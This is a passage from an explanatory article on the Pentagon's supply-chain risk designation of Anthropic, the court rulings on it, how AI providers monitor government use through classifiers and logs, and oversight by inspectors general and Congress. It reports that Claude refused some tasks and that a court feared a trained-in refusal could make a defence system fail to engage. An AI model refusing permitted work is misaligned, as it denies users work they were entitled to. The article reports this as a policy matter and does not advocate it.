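The two courts that considered the episode drew opposite conclusions. Lin could not see how asking one question, without trying to stop the operation, made the company likely to commit sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court in Washington described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as expected. Neither court held a trial. Roger Parloff, who covered Lin's July hearing for Lawfare, reports that both sides wanted a decision on the written record, so nobody cross-examined the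 executive about what the comment meant.

A contract could avoid this by naming someone the provider may ask about past uses and setting a deadline for the answer. OpenAI's published extracts include no such terms, although its cleared staff may be able to ask informally.

### How the dispute became two court cases

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier through which somebody might sabotage or interfere with government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because Hegseth was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

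Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order this.

The formal designations followed in early March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. It won before Lin in August and lost in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in September:

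| | Lin's ruling, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
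| Gaps in the procedure | Serious | Harmless |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

### Why the rulings differ

The difference comes partly from the wording of the laws. Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts by hostile parties, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a negotiation, so its conduct did not fit that reading. She added that the legal test would be meaningless if a supplier counted as an adversary whenever it asked awkward questions or insisted on its terms.

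Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under FASCSA without bad intentions, because the test is the effect on the product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority found that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks.

The two courts also read the same events differently, so wording only partly explains their disagreement. Lin saw the Pentagon's actions as retaliation. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the public quarrel, and Michael complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's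 Mythos model for sensitive work. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted a simpler explanation, that the Pentagon had excluded a supplier for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that left this out. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. Lin held that these failures might have affected the outcome, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company controlled deployed models. Under FASCSA, the majority found it enough that the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic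 and let it contest the decision afterwards. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as saying that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

The majority's reasoning about the technology has the widest consequences for usage limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that although the government had dropped its claim about control after deployment, the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Katsas wrote that because the company was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

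Some of the evidence for that fear is weak. The majority pointed to tasks that Claude had refused, but Anthropic had since resolved those problems, and the refusals at the CDC involved the ordinary commercial model. The Pentagon also tests each new version before deploying it. But testing with sample prompts can't rule out a refusal in a situation that nobody anticipated, so the majority's concern doesn't depend on Anthropic being dishonest.

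A provider that leaves a limit on paper cannot enforce it on a network it cannot see. If it trains the model to observe the limit, the ruling may allow the government to treat the training as manipulation and exclude the provider. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the definition, read literally, could cover all of them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* expects that the government could use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. The Pentagon would still have to find that the restriction endangered national security, which would be harder if it had agreed to the restriction in the contract.

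Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for much the same reason. She argued that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor has to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

For now the FASCSA designation stands, and one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, with the same three judges or the full court. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) lists the former CIA director Leon Panetta among Anthropic's supporters. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. In the latest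 known step, on 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Neither ruling decided whether the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or whether either use would be lawful. Anthropic sued over its own exclusion, so the courts examined only how the government had treated a supplier.

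### Is OpenAI's agreement easier to enforce?

OpenAI claims that its safety stack and security-cleared staff make its red lines "more enforceable" than Anthropic's. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accused OpenAI of "safety theater" within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to it.

Suppose a Pentagon office uploads location records for a million Americans, bought from a data broker, and asks a model to find everyone who attended certain protests. Anthropic's terms would clearly forbid this, but Anthropic would not know it had happened. OpenAI's terms, as amended in March, would also forbid it. A classifier might flag the size of the dataset and the type of question, and a cleared researcher might then ask what the work was for.

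The office might reply that the records belong to foreigners, or that it is testing software on artificial data. OpenAI could not check either claim independently. It could accept the answer, or block the request and risk obstructing lawful work. If it disbelieved the answer, it could end the contract, which is the remedy it names. OpenAI is therefore more likely than Anthropic was to notice a breach, and it may be able to stop one, but it is not clearly in a stronger position once the Pentagon insists that the use is lawful.

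Amodei's charge is weakest for openly forbidden requests and for weapons that need a model on board, because OpenAI's classifiers and cloud-only rule could make a real difference there. It is strongest where the legality of a use depends on facts outside the prompt. OpenAI also has fewer limits to enforce, since its contract permits some uses of autonomous weapons that Anthropic's would have forbidden.

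Ending the contract would probably achieve more for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because Anthropic's deployed copies keep working. If OpenAI still runs the safety stack, it may also be able to withdraw the service. But Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and Trump warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. The government did not carry out either threat, so no court has ruled on whether it could force a provider to continue. A company that tried to leave during a war would have to expect the government to try to force it to stay.

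Leaving a government contract is also expensive. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small sum for a company of its size. The designation put far more revenue at risk because it also affected contractors that used Claude in their own products. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

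Anthropic withstood the government's measures, helped by an early injunction from Judge Lin, and listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier that depended on defence work might have given in. Other companies can see the consequences of Anthropic's refusal, and Lin concluded that the measures were meant to make an example of it.

### How Microsoft learned about an Israeli unit

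A provider can act against a government customer when it has the evidence and the means, as Microsoft did in 2025. That August, The Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and in September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

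Microsoft's monitoring had not flagged the Israeli military's activity. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the military was breaking Microsoft's terms, but Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers. Its commitments to customers also prevented it from reading the stored material. The journalists had sources who knew what the recordings were and what the unit did with them. Once Microsoft knew what to look for, it could find support for parts of the newspaper's account without opening any files, because its own business records showed how much storage the customer used in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.

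The case is encouraging in one respect, because the provider needed only billing records to confirm a specific allegation. An AI company that knew only how many requests each military office sent, and when, might also be able to confirm an allegation after a press report.

But Microsoft acted late, and its action did not undo the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Microsoft could switch the services off because it ran the cloud, an advantage Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. Journalists are also much less likely to learn about work on an American classified network, where a source who talks to them may go to prison.

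### Oversight from inside the government

If the provider cannot check how the government uses a model, somebody with access to classified records has to. Inspectors general, the watchdogs within government departments, already exist for this kind of work, and the Pentagon's can obtain classified records and question staff. Unlike an AI company, an inspector general could establish whether a court order covered the data in a prompt, or whether an officer really reviewed a list of targets.

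Inspectors general have limited independence. The law allows the secretary of defense to stop an investigation that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, although Congress must be told. The president can also replace inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's along with more than a dozen others in January 2025. They work mostly through audits and complaints, so misuse that nobody reports could continue for a long time.

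Congress can demand documents, hold hearings and refuse to fund a programme. It can also turn a company's usage limit into law by banning the purchase of Americans' data or requiring human control over certain weapons. Such a law would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by choosing a more compliant one.

But Congress depends on what the government tells it. Hegseth's letters about Anthropic omitted an explanation that the law required, and the committees did not ask for it. AI companies may also find it harder to inform Congress themselves. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* briefly reports that Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their work, and to handle those requests jointly with it. A provider worried about a military use would then have to coordinate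 its answers to Congress with its customer's superiors.

A Senate bill covers incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Even if it passed, suppliers could report only the incidents they knew about, so the bill would be more effective for a model running under OpenAI's arrangement than for one like Claude Gov.

An investigator could use logs held by the agency to see what people asked a model to do. Claude Gov already logs risk scores, for example, but nobody has said publicly whether an inspector general reads them or how long the system keeps them. An agency could store full prompts and answers in a form that its staff cannot alter, and give the inspector general direct access. The provider would not have to see any of this material, but it could supply the classifier that picks out which exchanges to read.

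A promise to keep such records may not be enough. In an unrelated dispute over a Pentagon initiative called Project Meridian, Defense Daily reports that Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, including internal emails. The Pentagon had already said it would, but she saw this as asking for trust without verification. She could give the order because someone had sued, whereas people whose data a classified system has searched usually do not know they have a reason to sue.

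Cleared outside auditors are also still only an idea. OpenAI's cleared researchers can do part of the job, but they work for a company that wants to keep the contract. The Pentagon told OpenAI in March that it planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, which would discuss problems but not inspect records. An auditor would need a security clearance, access to the agency's logs and the right to report a breach to Congress or an inspector general without asking the agency first. Someone other than the agency or the provider would also have to choose and pay the auditor, because both have reasons to prefer one who finds nothing.
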